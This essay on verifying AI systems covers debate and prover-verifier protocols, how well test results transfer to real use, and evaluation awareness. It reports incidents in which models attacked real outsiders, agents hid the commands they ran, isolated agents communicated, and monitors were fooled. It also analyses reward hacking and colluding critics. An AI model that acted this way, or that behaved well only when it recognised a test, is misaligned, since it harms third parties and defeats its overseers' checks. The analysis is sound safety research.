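Suppose two provers, Alice and Bob, add up the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6. Alice reports a total of 31 and Bob reports 33. The verifier asks each for the totals of the first and second halves, which must add up to the total that prover gave. Alice and Bob must then disagree about at least one half. The verifier picks a half they disagree about, asks for the totals of its two halves, and continues until one number is left.

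| Part of the list | Alice's total | Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| All eight numbers | 31 | 33 |
| 5, 9, 2, 6 | 22 | 24 |
| 5, 9 | 14 | 16 |
| 9 | 9 | 11 |

The verifier looks up the sixth number, finds a 9 and rejects Bob's total. A billion numbers would take 30 halvings, but the verifier would still look up only one number.

An honest prover always wins this game, however much computing power the other has. An auditor who faces only an owner has to choose the halves at random, but here the provers' disagreement shows the verifier where to look. The last question is also about a real item on the list, which a lawyer can judge, unlike the last question in the sum-check protocol. A protocol with two opposed provers can therefore use human judgement as an oracle without the robustness that a single-prover protocol needs.

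Bob's defeat shows only that Bob was wrong. The verifier can accept Alice's total only if at least one of the two is honest.

An opponent would also help with claims about rare failures, where the owner's help alone saves an auditor little work. Suppose the owner judges a model's answers to 75,000 random requests and reports that 75, or 0.1%, are harmful. The auditor will reject the claim if more than 150 are harmful. A rival company that has seen the same answers may name 76 that the owner wrongly labelled harmless. If the auditor agrees about all 76, the count is at least 151 and the auditor rejects the claim. The auditor judges at most 76 answers instead of 3,000. If the true harm rate is 0.3%, the sample contains about 225 harmful answers, so a capable rival will have more than enough to name.

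### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In one of their examples, two debaters are asked where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to consider only the line of argument that the debaters chose to contest, not every argument about the two places.

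The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question, but they prove that if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE. For example, if the debaters disagree about how many prime numbers there are below 2^200, they can keep halving the range in dispute until one number is left, and the judge only has to check the addition and test whether that number is prime. But an honest debater has to know the count, and the best method the paper cites for computing it would take about 2^100 steps.

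Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, reduce the honest side's work. They consider a procedure of T steps, some of which are human judgements:

1. Alice carries out the procedure, predicts what a human would say at each judgement, and writes down every step.
2. Bob names a step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The verifier checks that step, and asks a human if it is a judgement.

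The number of human judgements does not grow with T. Each honest debater needs on the order of T log T computing steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The verifier questions separate copies of Alice that cannot communicate, to stop her from changing her record when Bob objects. Humans judge the disputes only during training. Afterwards, users rely on Alice's output unless Bob objects.

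The judge also has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits the judge must inspect. For a circuit with about a million gates, 23 bits are enough. Twenty identify the gate Bob disputes, and the other three are the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. Any function that depends on all n bits of its input requires at least log₂ n bits, so no debate could do much better.

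Human judges don't always agree, so the 2023 paper also covers random judgements. In this case, Alice states the probability of each answer. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, for instance, she might state that 75% of raters would find a particular study flawed. If Bob disputes this figure, the verifier asks many raters and compares their answers with it. If he doesn't, the debaters generate a random number together, use it to draw an answer with the stated probability, and go on to the next step.

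Small misstatements could add up over a long procedure, so the theorem requires the procedure to be *K-Lipschitz*. This means that if no judgement's probability changes by more than p, the probability of the final result changes by less than Kp. The verifier then needs on the order of K² judgements, accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5, and accepts a false one with probability at most 2/5.

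In a majority vote over 10,000 judgements, K is about 80 if each judgement is about equally likely to be yes or no. K² is then 6,400, so debate saves little. If each judgement is yes with probability 60%, K is only about 9. The constants in the published protocol are so large that even for K = 1 the verifier would need about 20 million judgements.

A dishonest debater can exploit errors that a judge makes consistently. If a lawyer always misjudges the same 1% of clauses, the errors hardly affect a random sample of clauses. But a debater who knows which clauses those are can lie only about them and win every dispute about them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can tolerate such errors.

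### Flaws that neither side can find

Writing out every step is impractical for very long arguments. In a *recursive* debate, Alice instead divides her claim into a few subclaims, Bob picks one, Alice divides that one, and they continue until a human can judge what is left. This fails if Bob knows that the argument has a flaw but can't locate it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this *obfuscated arguments problem* with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime, although it is the product of two enormous primes. Bob can use a quick test to learn that she is wrong. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. To expose her, Bob would have to keep choosing a range with a factor in it until only one number was left, which amounts to factoring the number,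 and nobody knows a feasible way to do that. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had also arisen in experiments.

In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob gives a probability for each subclaim instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether his figure is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and in the last round a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says one of these figures is too low, she gains 0.1 with probability 90% and loses 0.9 with probability 10%, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can still be certain that her main claim is false, because he knows that one of the ten subclaims is.

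The same tactic can defeat an honest Alice. Suppose her claim depends on all 1,000 clauses of a contract being good, and they are. Bob estimates that exactly one is bad and that each is equally likely to be the bad one. He therefore gives her claim no chance of being true. But his estimate for each clause is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so Alice earns almost nothing by pointing out the error.

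The theorem therefore requires *ρ-stability*, which means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. For the contract, ρ is 1,000. If two thirds of studies support a drug, ρ is 4 for the claim that most of them do, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

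Suppose Alice divides claims into q subclaims at each of d levels. The theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** Suppose that, for all but a share γ of claims, Alice can answer every subclaim correctly, and that for all but a share γ her way of dividing the claim is ρ-stable throughout. Then for at least 1 − 2γ of claims, honesty earns her an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
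- **Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice's, Bob has one that limits her average payoff to the share of claims she answers correctly divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small number η.

Soundness doesn't require stability, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing extra on average from an obfuscated argument. But she may still succeed with individual false claims, and Bob's strategy depends on hers. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

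Bob needs on the order of q · 2^(3q) · nd²/η² steps for a claim of n bits, and each step may consult Alice's strategy. Suppose a majority of three subclaims decides each claim and all three are true, so that ρ is 1.5. With ten levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed a payoff of about 1/86. To notice that she is wrong about 10% of claims, Bob needs an η of about 0.001, which puts the bound above 100 billion steps. The full argument has only 59,049 subclaims at the lowest level, so this protocol saves work only for much deeper arguments.

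*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees. Alice states which subclaims are true. She loses if Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that give him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one if her conclusion is false. Suppose Alice states that two thirds of studies support the drug, but most do not. Bob then picks at random from the studies she counts as favourable, at least a quarter of which do not support the drug. If she states that 50 of 99 studies support it, he objects that a single error would change the result.

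With ρ = 4 and five levels, each run exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/1,024, so about 3,070 runs give a 95% chance of exposing it at least once. If each claim has 99 subclaims, the lowest level contains about 9.5 billion of them. The guarantee holds for each claim separately, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as an oracle needs at least on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flawed subclaim. ρ also links their work to single-prover protocols. If a result stays the same no matter which share ε of its questions is answered wrongly, as Chen and colleagues require, then ρ is at most about 1/ε. For the contract, where ρ is 1,000, a second system therefore saves a great deal of work if it can recognise the bad clause, but almost none if it can only guess.

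### Choosing the better of two models

Competing provers can also help a verifier compare two models. Suppose one model errs on one input in a billion and another on two in a billion. The verifier would need to test billions of random inputs to tell which is better. It would do much better to check only the inputs on which the models disagree, but it can't find those by sampling.

Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, use two provers, at least one of which is honest, to help a verifier choose between two models. With high probability, the verifier chooses a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, and it checks the correct output for only one input. With a single prover, it would need the correct output for almost every possible input to get a similar guarantee. The difference matters when correct outputs are expensive to establish. In their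 example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking a prediction may require making and purifying the proteins.

The verifier uses the halving method to obtain the total probability of all inputs on which the models disagree. It then draws random inputs from this set by *certified sampling*. Suppose the models disagree on four inputs, with probabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a billion. Listed in a fixed order, they give running totals of 1, 3, 6 and 10. The verifier picks a random number between 0 and 10, say 4.6, and asks the provers which input takes the running total past it. An honest prover names the third input. The verifier uses the halving method again to confirm that the total is 3 before that input and 6 after it. Each input comes up in proportion to its probability, and a dishonest prover can't substitute another.

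If the models give yes-or-no answers, exactly one of them is right on each input drawn. When one model's error rate is more than twice the other's, it is wrong on more than two thirds of these inputs, and the published formula requires about 430 draws to identify the better model with 95% confidence. When one model's error rate is more than 1.1 times the other's, it may be wrong on only slightly more than 52% of these inputs, and the formula requires about 21,000 draws.

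The verifier has to check the truth itself on at most one of these inputs. It asks both provers for the right answers, and the first time they disagree, it checks that answer and from then on relies on the prover who was right. The provers still have to know the truth about every input drawn, so somebody has to do the experiments. If some errors are worse than others, the verifier samples inputs more often where the two predictions are far apart, and the guaranteed factor becomes 3 + ε.

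The honest prover may have to do an infeasible amount of work, because finding the disagreements can require running both models on every possible input. For 100-bit inputs, that is about 10^30 runs. Canetti and colleagues show that this is unavoidable in general. Suppose each model outputs yes on only one secret input, and one of the models is always correct. Someone who can only query the models must find one of the two secret inputs to tell which model that is. Having the models' code doesn't remove the difficulty, since a fast general method would also quickly solve 3-SAT, a logic problem that computer scientists believe takes exponential time.

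The work is manageable for some simple models. If each model depends on only ten known yes-or-no features, the provers must consider at most 2^20 combinations, or about a million. The provers also have less work if the verifier accepts an additional error of η. Ignoring constant factors, for η = 0.1% and ε = 0.1, the provers run the models on about 100,000 random inputs and need the true answers for about 100 of them.

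The guarantee without this additional error requires the verifier to look up the probability of any input. The verifier can't do this for requests from real users, but it can for generated requests if it treats the generator's random bits as the input, since every string of bits is equally likely.

### Experiments with trained systems

In the first debate experiment, from 2018, two players showed a judge six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge, a small neural network, named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. When the dishonest player didn't have to commit to a false digit beforehand, accuracy fell to 74.4%.

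In *prover-verifier games*, which Cem Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, the verifier is also a neural network and learns how to use the prover's messages. Hammond and Adam-Day trained GPT-4o as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o mini as the verifier to decide whether Python programs met their specifications. Half the programs contained a subtle bug. A verifier that could question one prover over several rounds, or two provers that could not communicate with each other, was around 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The gain was smaller when two opposed provers debated.

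One difficulty with these games is that a prover has to learn to solve problems and explain the solutions at the same time. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the two tasks. One model solves the problem, and a second, the translator, turns the answer into a proof for the verifier. In half of the games, the translator has to defend a wrong answer instead, and it receives the right answer so that it can avoid defending it. The paper proves that an equilibrium of this game gives a complete and sound proof system, but training may not reach an equilibrium.

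Showing that a verifier resists a few deceptive strategies is much weaker than showing that it is sound. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the prover, Sonnet 4.6, argued for wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, and the weaker verifier, Haiku 4.5, accepted 6.1% of them. The rate rose to 9.1% when Sonnet 4.6 was told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. The paper notes that these figures do not bound the success of every possible prover.

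Debate can also make training more reliable. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its answers correct. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell as it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When they added a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and the later decline largely disappeared. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%. Without a word limit, though, the critic wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this.

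*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of debater and judge on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

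People may benefit more from debate than weaker models do. In Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged statements about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from only one side did not help. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that fall may be due to chance.

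An accuracy of 57.6% is far below that in the theorems, where the honest side nearly always wins. The theorems reduce a dispute to one small question that the judge can answer correctly, but the people in this experiment had to weigh whole arguments about unfamiliar subjects. Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. The best version with several judges, which gave their votes different weights, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

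### When the two sides do not oppose each other

Debate requires two systems with the same abilities and proper incentives to compete, and one of them must be truthful. Chen and colleagues doubt that these conditions are realistic. The requirements also vary by protocol. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side can win against an opponent with far more computing power, but it must spot the false step and predict how a human would judge that step. In prover-estimator debate, the honest estimator needs somewhat more computing power than its opponent.

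Two copies of one model have equal abilities, and experimenters often use them. Kenton and colleagues had one model play both roles, and Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides. But copies tend to have the same blind spots. If neither notices that a clause is bad, the judge has no dispute to settle.

The two systems may also collude. If Bob notices a false claim and stays silent, the verifier accepts it without checking anything. Only one side can win the contest, so Bob gives up a reward by staying silent. Irving and colleagues add that the two sides can't both gain by trading favours over many debates, because whatever one gains, the other loses. This reasoning assumes that each system pursues only the reward from the debate. Two copies that shared some other aim could both stay silent whenever that served the aim, perhaps without communicating, since each could work out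 what the other would do.

Rival companies are more likely to be real opponents. According to Canetti and colleagues, one protocol for checking computations with competing provers is already in commercial use and gives the provers an incentive to be truthful. But if both companies need certificates, they may prefer not to object to each other's claims, so the reward for exposing a false claim has to be worth more to each company than the other's silence.

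A verifier can instead use provers that share a goal, as in the linearity test with two copies of a system. Hammond and Adam-Day include protocols of this kind, which depend on isolating the provers from each other rather than giving them opposed goals. The efficient form of doubly-efficient debate needs isolation as well as opposed goals, because it involves questioning separate copies of each debater.

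The verifier can also test the critic by planting errors. If Bob reports all of 59 randomly chosen planted errors, the verifier has 95% confidence that he reports at least 95% of errors of that kind. But a colluding critic that can tell planted errors from real ones would report only the planted ones. To guard against that, the lawyer would also have to read the clauses Bob didn't object to, and would again need to read nearly all of them to be fairly sure of finding a single bad clause that both systems were hiding.

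## Whether test results carry over to real use

A critic can point out faults only in answers that somebody has collected, and before a model's release nearly all of those come from tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. The institute found no confirmed case. A company that wants to use these models has to decide whether they would behave as well on its own projects, which depends on how well a model could tell those projects from the staged ones.

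### The transfer bound

An input here means everything that reaches the model: the request, the owner's hidden instructions, the earlier conversation, and whatever the model's files and tools return. Let T be the distribution of inputs under test and U the distribution in real use. If the model is a fixed function of its input, each input has a fixed probability of producing a given behaviour, such as a harmful answer. The rate of that behaviour under test is the average of this probability over T, and the rate in real use is the average over U.

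Let τ be the total variation distance between T and U, the largest gap in the probability they assign to any set of inputs. As Srivastava notes, one can then draw a test input and a real input as a pair, each with its proper distribution, so that the two are identical with probability 1 − τ, and no way of pairing them does better. When the two inputs are identical, the model is equally likely to misbehave on both. Only the remaining share τ of pairs can make the rates differ, so

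|rate in use − rate under test| ≤ τ.

The same distance measures how well anyone can tell tests from use. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a guesser sees an input from T or from U. The best possible guesser is right with probability 1/2 + τ/2. A guesser's *advantage* is twice its accuracy minus 1, so the best possible advantage is τ.

After 3,000 clean tests, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate under test is below 0.1%. If the best guesser is right 75% of the time, τ is 0.5, and the rate in use could be as high as 50.1%. To certify a rate in use of 0.3%, the auditor would need to know that no guesser is right more than 50.1% of the time.

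### Differences that the model cannot detect

Some differences between T and U don't matter, because no efficient program can detect them. For example, a generator may expand a 256-bit seed into thousands of random-looking bits. It can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible strings of that length, so the statistical distance between its output and truly random strings is close to 1. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can tell the two apart.

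When test inputs are hard to tell apart from inputs in real use, a model with limited computing power can't behave very differently on the two, because its behaviour could be used to distinguish them. Anyone could run the model on an input, guess "use" if the behaviour appears, and guess "test" if it doesn't. The advantage of this guesser equals the rate of the behaviour in use minus its rate under test. If no program about the size of the model plus a detector for the behaviour has an advantage above α, the two rates differ by at most α.

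The behaviour must take little computation to recognise, since the detector is part of the program. Suppose an assistant forwards encrypted files, which contain recipes in the tests and stolen medical records in real use. Nobody without the key can tell the difference. The assistant treats all the files alike, but it forwards stolen records in every real case and in none of the tests.

Long tasks give a model more evidence about whether it is being tested. Srivastava shows that if the test and real-use distributions for each of n independent inputs are at distance τ, the distance for the whole series is at most 1 − (1 − τ)^n. With τ = 1%, the distance for 100 inputs can reach 63%. An agent that works for hours may therefore recognise a test that it could not have recognised from the opening request.

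### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Two guessers can be equally accurate at telling tests from real requests and still imply very different risks. Suppose half of an auditor's tests are phrased like examination questions, which real requests never are, and the other half are exactly like real requests. A guesser who sees equal numbers of tests and real requests, and relies on the phrasing, is right 75% of the time. But any set of real requests is at least half as common in the tests as in real use, so a model that misbehaves in 0.1% of tests misbehaves in at most 0.2% of real use.

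Now suppose every test looks like a real request, but half of all real requests include something no test does, such as a long history with the same user. A guesser who relies on the history is also right 75% of the time. In this case, a model that misbehaves whenever that history is present passes every test and misbehaves in half of real use.

To keep its rate of misbehavior under test below 0.1%, a strategic system has to misbehave only on inputs that rarely occur in tests. The highest rate in use that the test result allows is the share of real inputs the system could pick out while mistaking at most 0.1% of tests for real use. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on telling two distributions apart. Estimating this share takes thousands of test inputs, because the auditor has to measure an error rate of 0.1%.

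### Generated requests and small groups

The bound also applies to artificial audit data. Couteau and colleagues show that if the generated and real distributions are within τ of each other, a rate within ε_c of the claim on generated data is within ε_c + τ of it on real data. The auditor needs independent grounds for τ. If a classifier tells generated requests from real ones with 55% accuracy, τ must be at least 10%, but a classifier's failure to distinguish them doesn't put an upper limit on τ, since a better one might succeed.

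Rates within small groups are more sensitive. If a group makes up at least a share β of the generated data, and β is larger than τ, Couteau and colleagues bound the error in a rate within the group by 2τ/(β − τ). For a group that makes up 2% of applicants and a τ of 0.5%, the bound is 67 percentage points.

That formula is more pessimistic than necessary. Let P be whichever of the two distributions gives the group C the larger share, and let Q be the other. For any event E,

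P(E | C) − Q(E | C) ≤ [P(E and C) − Q(E and C)] / P(C) ≤ τ/β.

The first step holds because dividing Q(E and C) by P(C) instead of the smaller Q(C) can only reduce the amount subtracted. The same argument applied to "not E" covers errors in the other direction. The error for the 2% group is therefore at most 25 percentage points, and it can be that large. If a hiring model selects 30% of the group in the generated data, selected members make up 0.6% of all applicants in that data. If they make up 1.1% of real applicants, and the group is still 2% of applicants, the true selection rate is 55%.

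Couteau and colleagues add that artificial data may represent minorities poorly. A generator that is accurate overall may thus make most of its errors on the groups that a fairness audit is about.

### Evidence that models recognise tests

Models could recognise some tests before 2026. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and correctly stated their purpose. Claude 3 Opus had remarked unprompted that a retrieval task looked like a test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the ability to detect tests increased with model size, following a power law. If that trend continues, test results that carry over well to real use for one generation of models may carry over poorly for the next.

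*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes on the internal states of six models to look for a distinction between test and deployment prompts. At the best layer of every model, the AUROC was above 0.7, meaning that a random test prompt scored higher than a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time. A guesser whose advantage is at most a at every cut-off has an AUROC of at most 1 − (1 − a)²/2, so an AUROC of 0.7 requires an advantage of at least 0.225 at some cut-off. For those prompts, the transfer bound can't be tighter than about 23 percentage points. The probes show that the models have information about which prompts are tests, but not that they act on it.

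*EvalDetectBench* (2026) shows a judge model a transcript and asks whether it comes from an evaluation or from deployment. The benchmark has 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 deployment transcripts, with new evaluation transcripts collected for each model to reflect its own behaviour. Chats make up 76% of the evaluation transcripts and 56% of the deployment ones, and the rest are mostly coding sessions. Calling every chat a test and everything else deployment therefore gives a 20-point advantage without recognising anything about testing. This is a confounder in a study of test recognition, but an auditor has to count it because a model could behave worse in coding sessions than in chats for any reason.

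Measured recognition gives only a lower limit on the best possible advantage. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on simulated cybersecurity tasks. The model's written reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, it named alignment in 45% of its answers. Another question might raise the figure again, and a strategic system might hide what it has recognised.

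Measuring an advantage also requires runs from real use, so neither figure is one. For example, a model that called everything a test would score 100% but have no advantage. Even a properly measured accuracy of 75% would justify the bound of about 50% only if the auditor had reason to think no feasible program could do better.

### Evidence that conduct changes

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. To find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary the evidence that it is being tested and see whether it acts differently.

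UK AISI tried this after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in the software project of a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the episode with simulated tools. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on during the long task, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the person was real and outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the target.

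With about four additions, the model said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 runs in 25. The result undermines the simple audit of asking a model what it would do. A question about an action is easy to tell apart from an opportunity to take it, so the transfer bound between them is close to 100%, which is too loose to guarantee anything.

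In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic reran three of the incidents from various points, changing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour until the evidence that its surroundings were real was unambiguous. An older model, Opus 4.7, attacked much less often when clues indicated that nobody had authorised the attack.

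These incidents are relevant to the assumption that misconduct in a simulation is weak evidence about real conduct. The initial inputs closely resembled those of an ordinary exercise, and the models treated a real network as part of the exercise. An evaluator who had excused earlier attacks because the model called its targets simulated would have been wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when a model suspects it is in a simulation.

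The assumption that tests cover the situations that arise in real use also failed. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misconduct this serious. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Such situations had almost no probability under T, so no number of clean tests could have ruled out misconduct in them.

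Test runs may not be independent. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. If 3,000 clean runs consist of groups of 30 that act alike, they amount to only 100 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 3%. Protocols that rely on questioning separate copies of a system lose their guarantee if the copies can communicate.

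METR also found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had in some places made it appear that they ran a different command from the one they did. The falsification was small in scale, but an auditor who judges conduct from such records assumes there is none.

### Drawing the tests from real use

If the auditor draws the tests at random from real inputs, τ is zero and nobody needs to measure recognition. Even a partial sample helps. If a tenth of the tests are real inputs, the rate in use is at most ten times the rate under test, or 1% in the example, although a guesser might tell tests from use with 95% accuracy. (Counting only the 300 real inputs gives the same 1%.)

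A new model has no real use to sample. Logged conversations with its predecessor contain replies that the new model would not have written, and users may ask a better model for different things. Agents are harder still to test from logs because their actions change what they see next, so only the opening request can come from a log and testers have to simulate everything after it. In the scenarios of Järviniemi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and each of the other six models in less than 10%.

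Connecting the agent to the real world removes that clue but means the test can do real harm. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute's tests of models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

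### Reviewing outputs after release

An auditor can also draw a random sample of the answers that a deployed model has already given. If a sample of 3,000 answers from last month contains no harmful ones, the auditor can be 95% confident that last month's harm rate was below 0.1%. This holds even if the model can recognise tests, provided that the auditor chooses the sample only after the answers are fixed.

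Auditing answers from real use detects harm only after it has happened. If an auditor reviews a random share q of all answers, the model gives an average of 1/q harmful answers by the time the auditor sees one, regardless of the harm rate. With 3,000 reviews for every million answers, that average is 333. If the owner first releases the model to 1% of its users and the auditor still reviews 3,000 answers in the same period, the average falls to about three. Such a staged release suits harms that can be repaired or compensated. It does not protect against a single catastrophic act, and a strategic system could behave well until the release is complete.

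The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying more on staged deployment and live monitoring. It points out that the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, appeared only during monitored use inside Anthropic, after a 24-hour review had cleared the model for that use.

Random review also misses rare events. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training. It found the seven runs that made up the four known incidents, and nothing else as serious. A random sample of 3,000 of those transcripts would have had about a one in 23,000 chance of including any of the seven runs.

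Finding such cases requires an automated search of every transcript, and the result depends on how well the software judges them. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set that included the fourth incident. Anthropic also found that its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Like the model, the monitor accepted the argument that the model's surroundings were simulated.

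### Giving the owner and the system a reason to behave

Game theory treats a test as one move in a longer interaction that also includes penalties, reputation and binding promises. On this view, a test is useful to the extent that it makes good conduct easier to secure.

Suppose an owner can save $10 million by neglecting safety training, and review after release has a 20% chance of exposing this. A penalty deters the owner only if it exceeds $50 million. If a test before release independently exposes half of all neglected models, the total chance of exposure rises to 60%, and a penalty of $17 million is enough. But if the owner trains the model to recognise the test, the test exposes nothing and the penalty must again exceed $50 million. The test also deters the owner only if the auditor is bound to run it properly and act on the result.

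The system may respond to incentives. Suppose it gains one unit by misbehaving in real use and loses 100 if it misbehaves in a test, perhaps because its owner retrains it. If it can't tell the two apart, it loses more than it gains on average by misbehaving when more than one situation in 101 is a test. A few realistic tests could then deter misconduct throughout real use. But the system can avoid the penalty by misbehaving only when it is almost sure that nobody is testing it, so the argument is weakest for the models that are best at recognising tests.

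It also assumes that a system weighs consequences in this way, and the replays give little support for that. Mythos 5 kept attacking in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm a real person. Penalties for the owner have a firmer basis, since the owner is a company that can calculate what it stands to lose and decides how to train the model.

### One evaluation read as a certificate

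Besides the replays, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges written by an automated pipeline. Each challenge named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% |
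| Opus 5 | 1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

An owner might cite the result for Opus 5.5 as evidence that the model seldom attacks outsiders. Several claims of different strength could stand behind that sentence:

- **On new challenges from the same pipeline, the rate is below 3%.** This follows with 95% confidence, because one run of each challenge gives 100 clean tests. It assumes that the 100 challenges are independent draws from the pipeline, that the runs did not influence one another and that the grading missed no attack. Repeating the same challenges would not safely lower the figure, since all runs of one challenge may turn out alike.
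- **On real tasks of the same kind, the rate is below 3%.** This follows only if the model can't tell the simulated tasks from real ones. Otherwise the limit is 3% + τ, and nobody has an upper limit on τ. Järviniemi and colleagues report that the newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, and they can't say whether the lower attack rates reflect better conduct or better recognition.
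- **The model holds back because it respects the limits of its task.** Opus 5.5 mostly gave such reasons in its written reasoning, so this follows if that reasoning is faithful. GPT-5.5 also had a rate of zero, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, and its rate might rise where an attack is easier.

The result for Mythos 5 is enough to reject the claim that it seldom attacks outsiders on such challenges, and the July incident shows that the behaviour also occurs outside simulations. For GPT-6 Astra, the test could overstate or understate how often it attacks in real use. The model usually said that its tool results were fabricated, so it might attack less often if it believed the targets were real.

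None of the figures applies to a later version of a model or to a different set of challenges. They also describe models without the cybersecurity filters that a released product may have. Anthropic's own simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident shows how much the choice of challenges matters. In that simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time. If an auditor had used UK AISI's challenges to certify a rate below 5% for either model, the rate in Anthropic's simulation would have been about six times that limit, although the two evaluations counted somewhat different actions.
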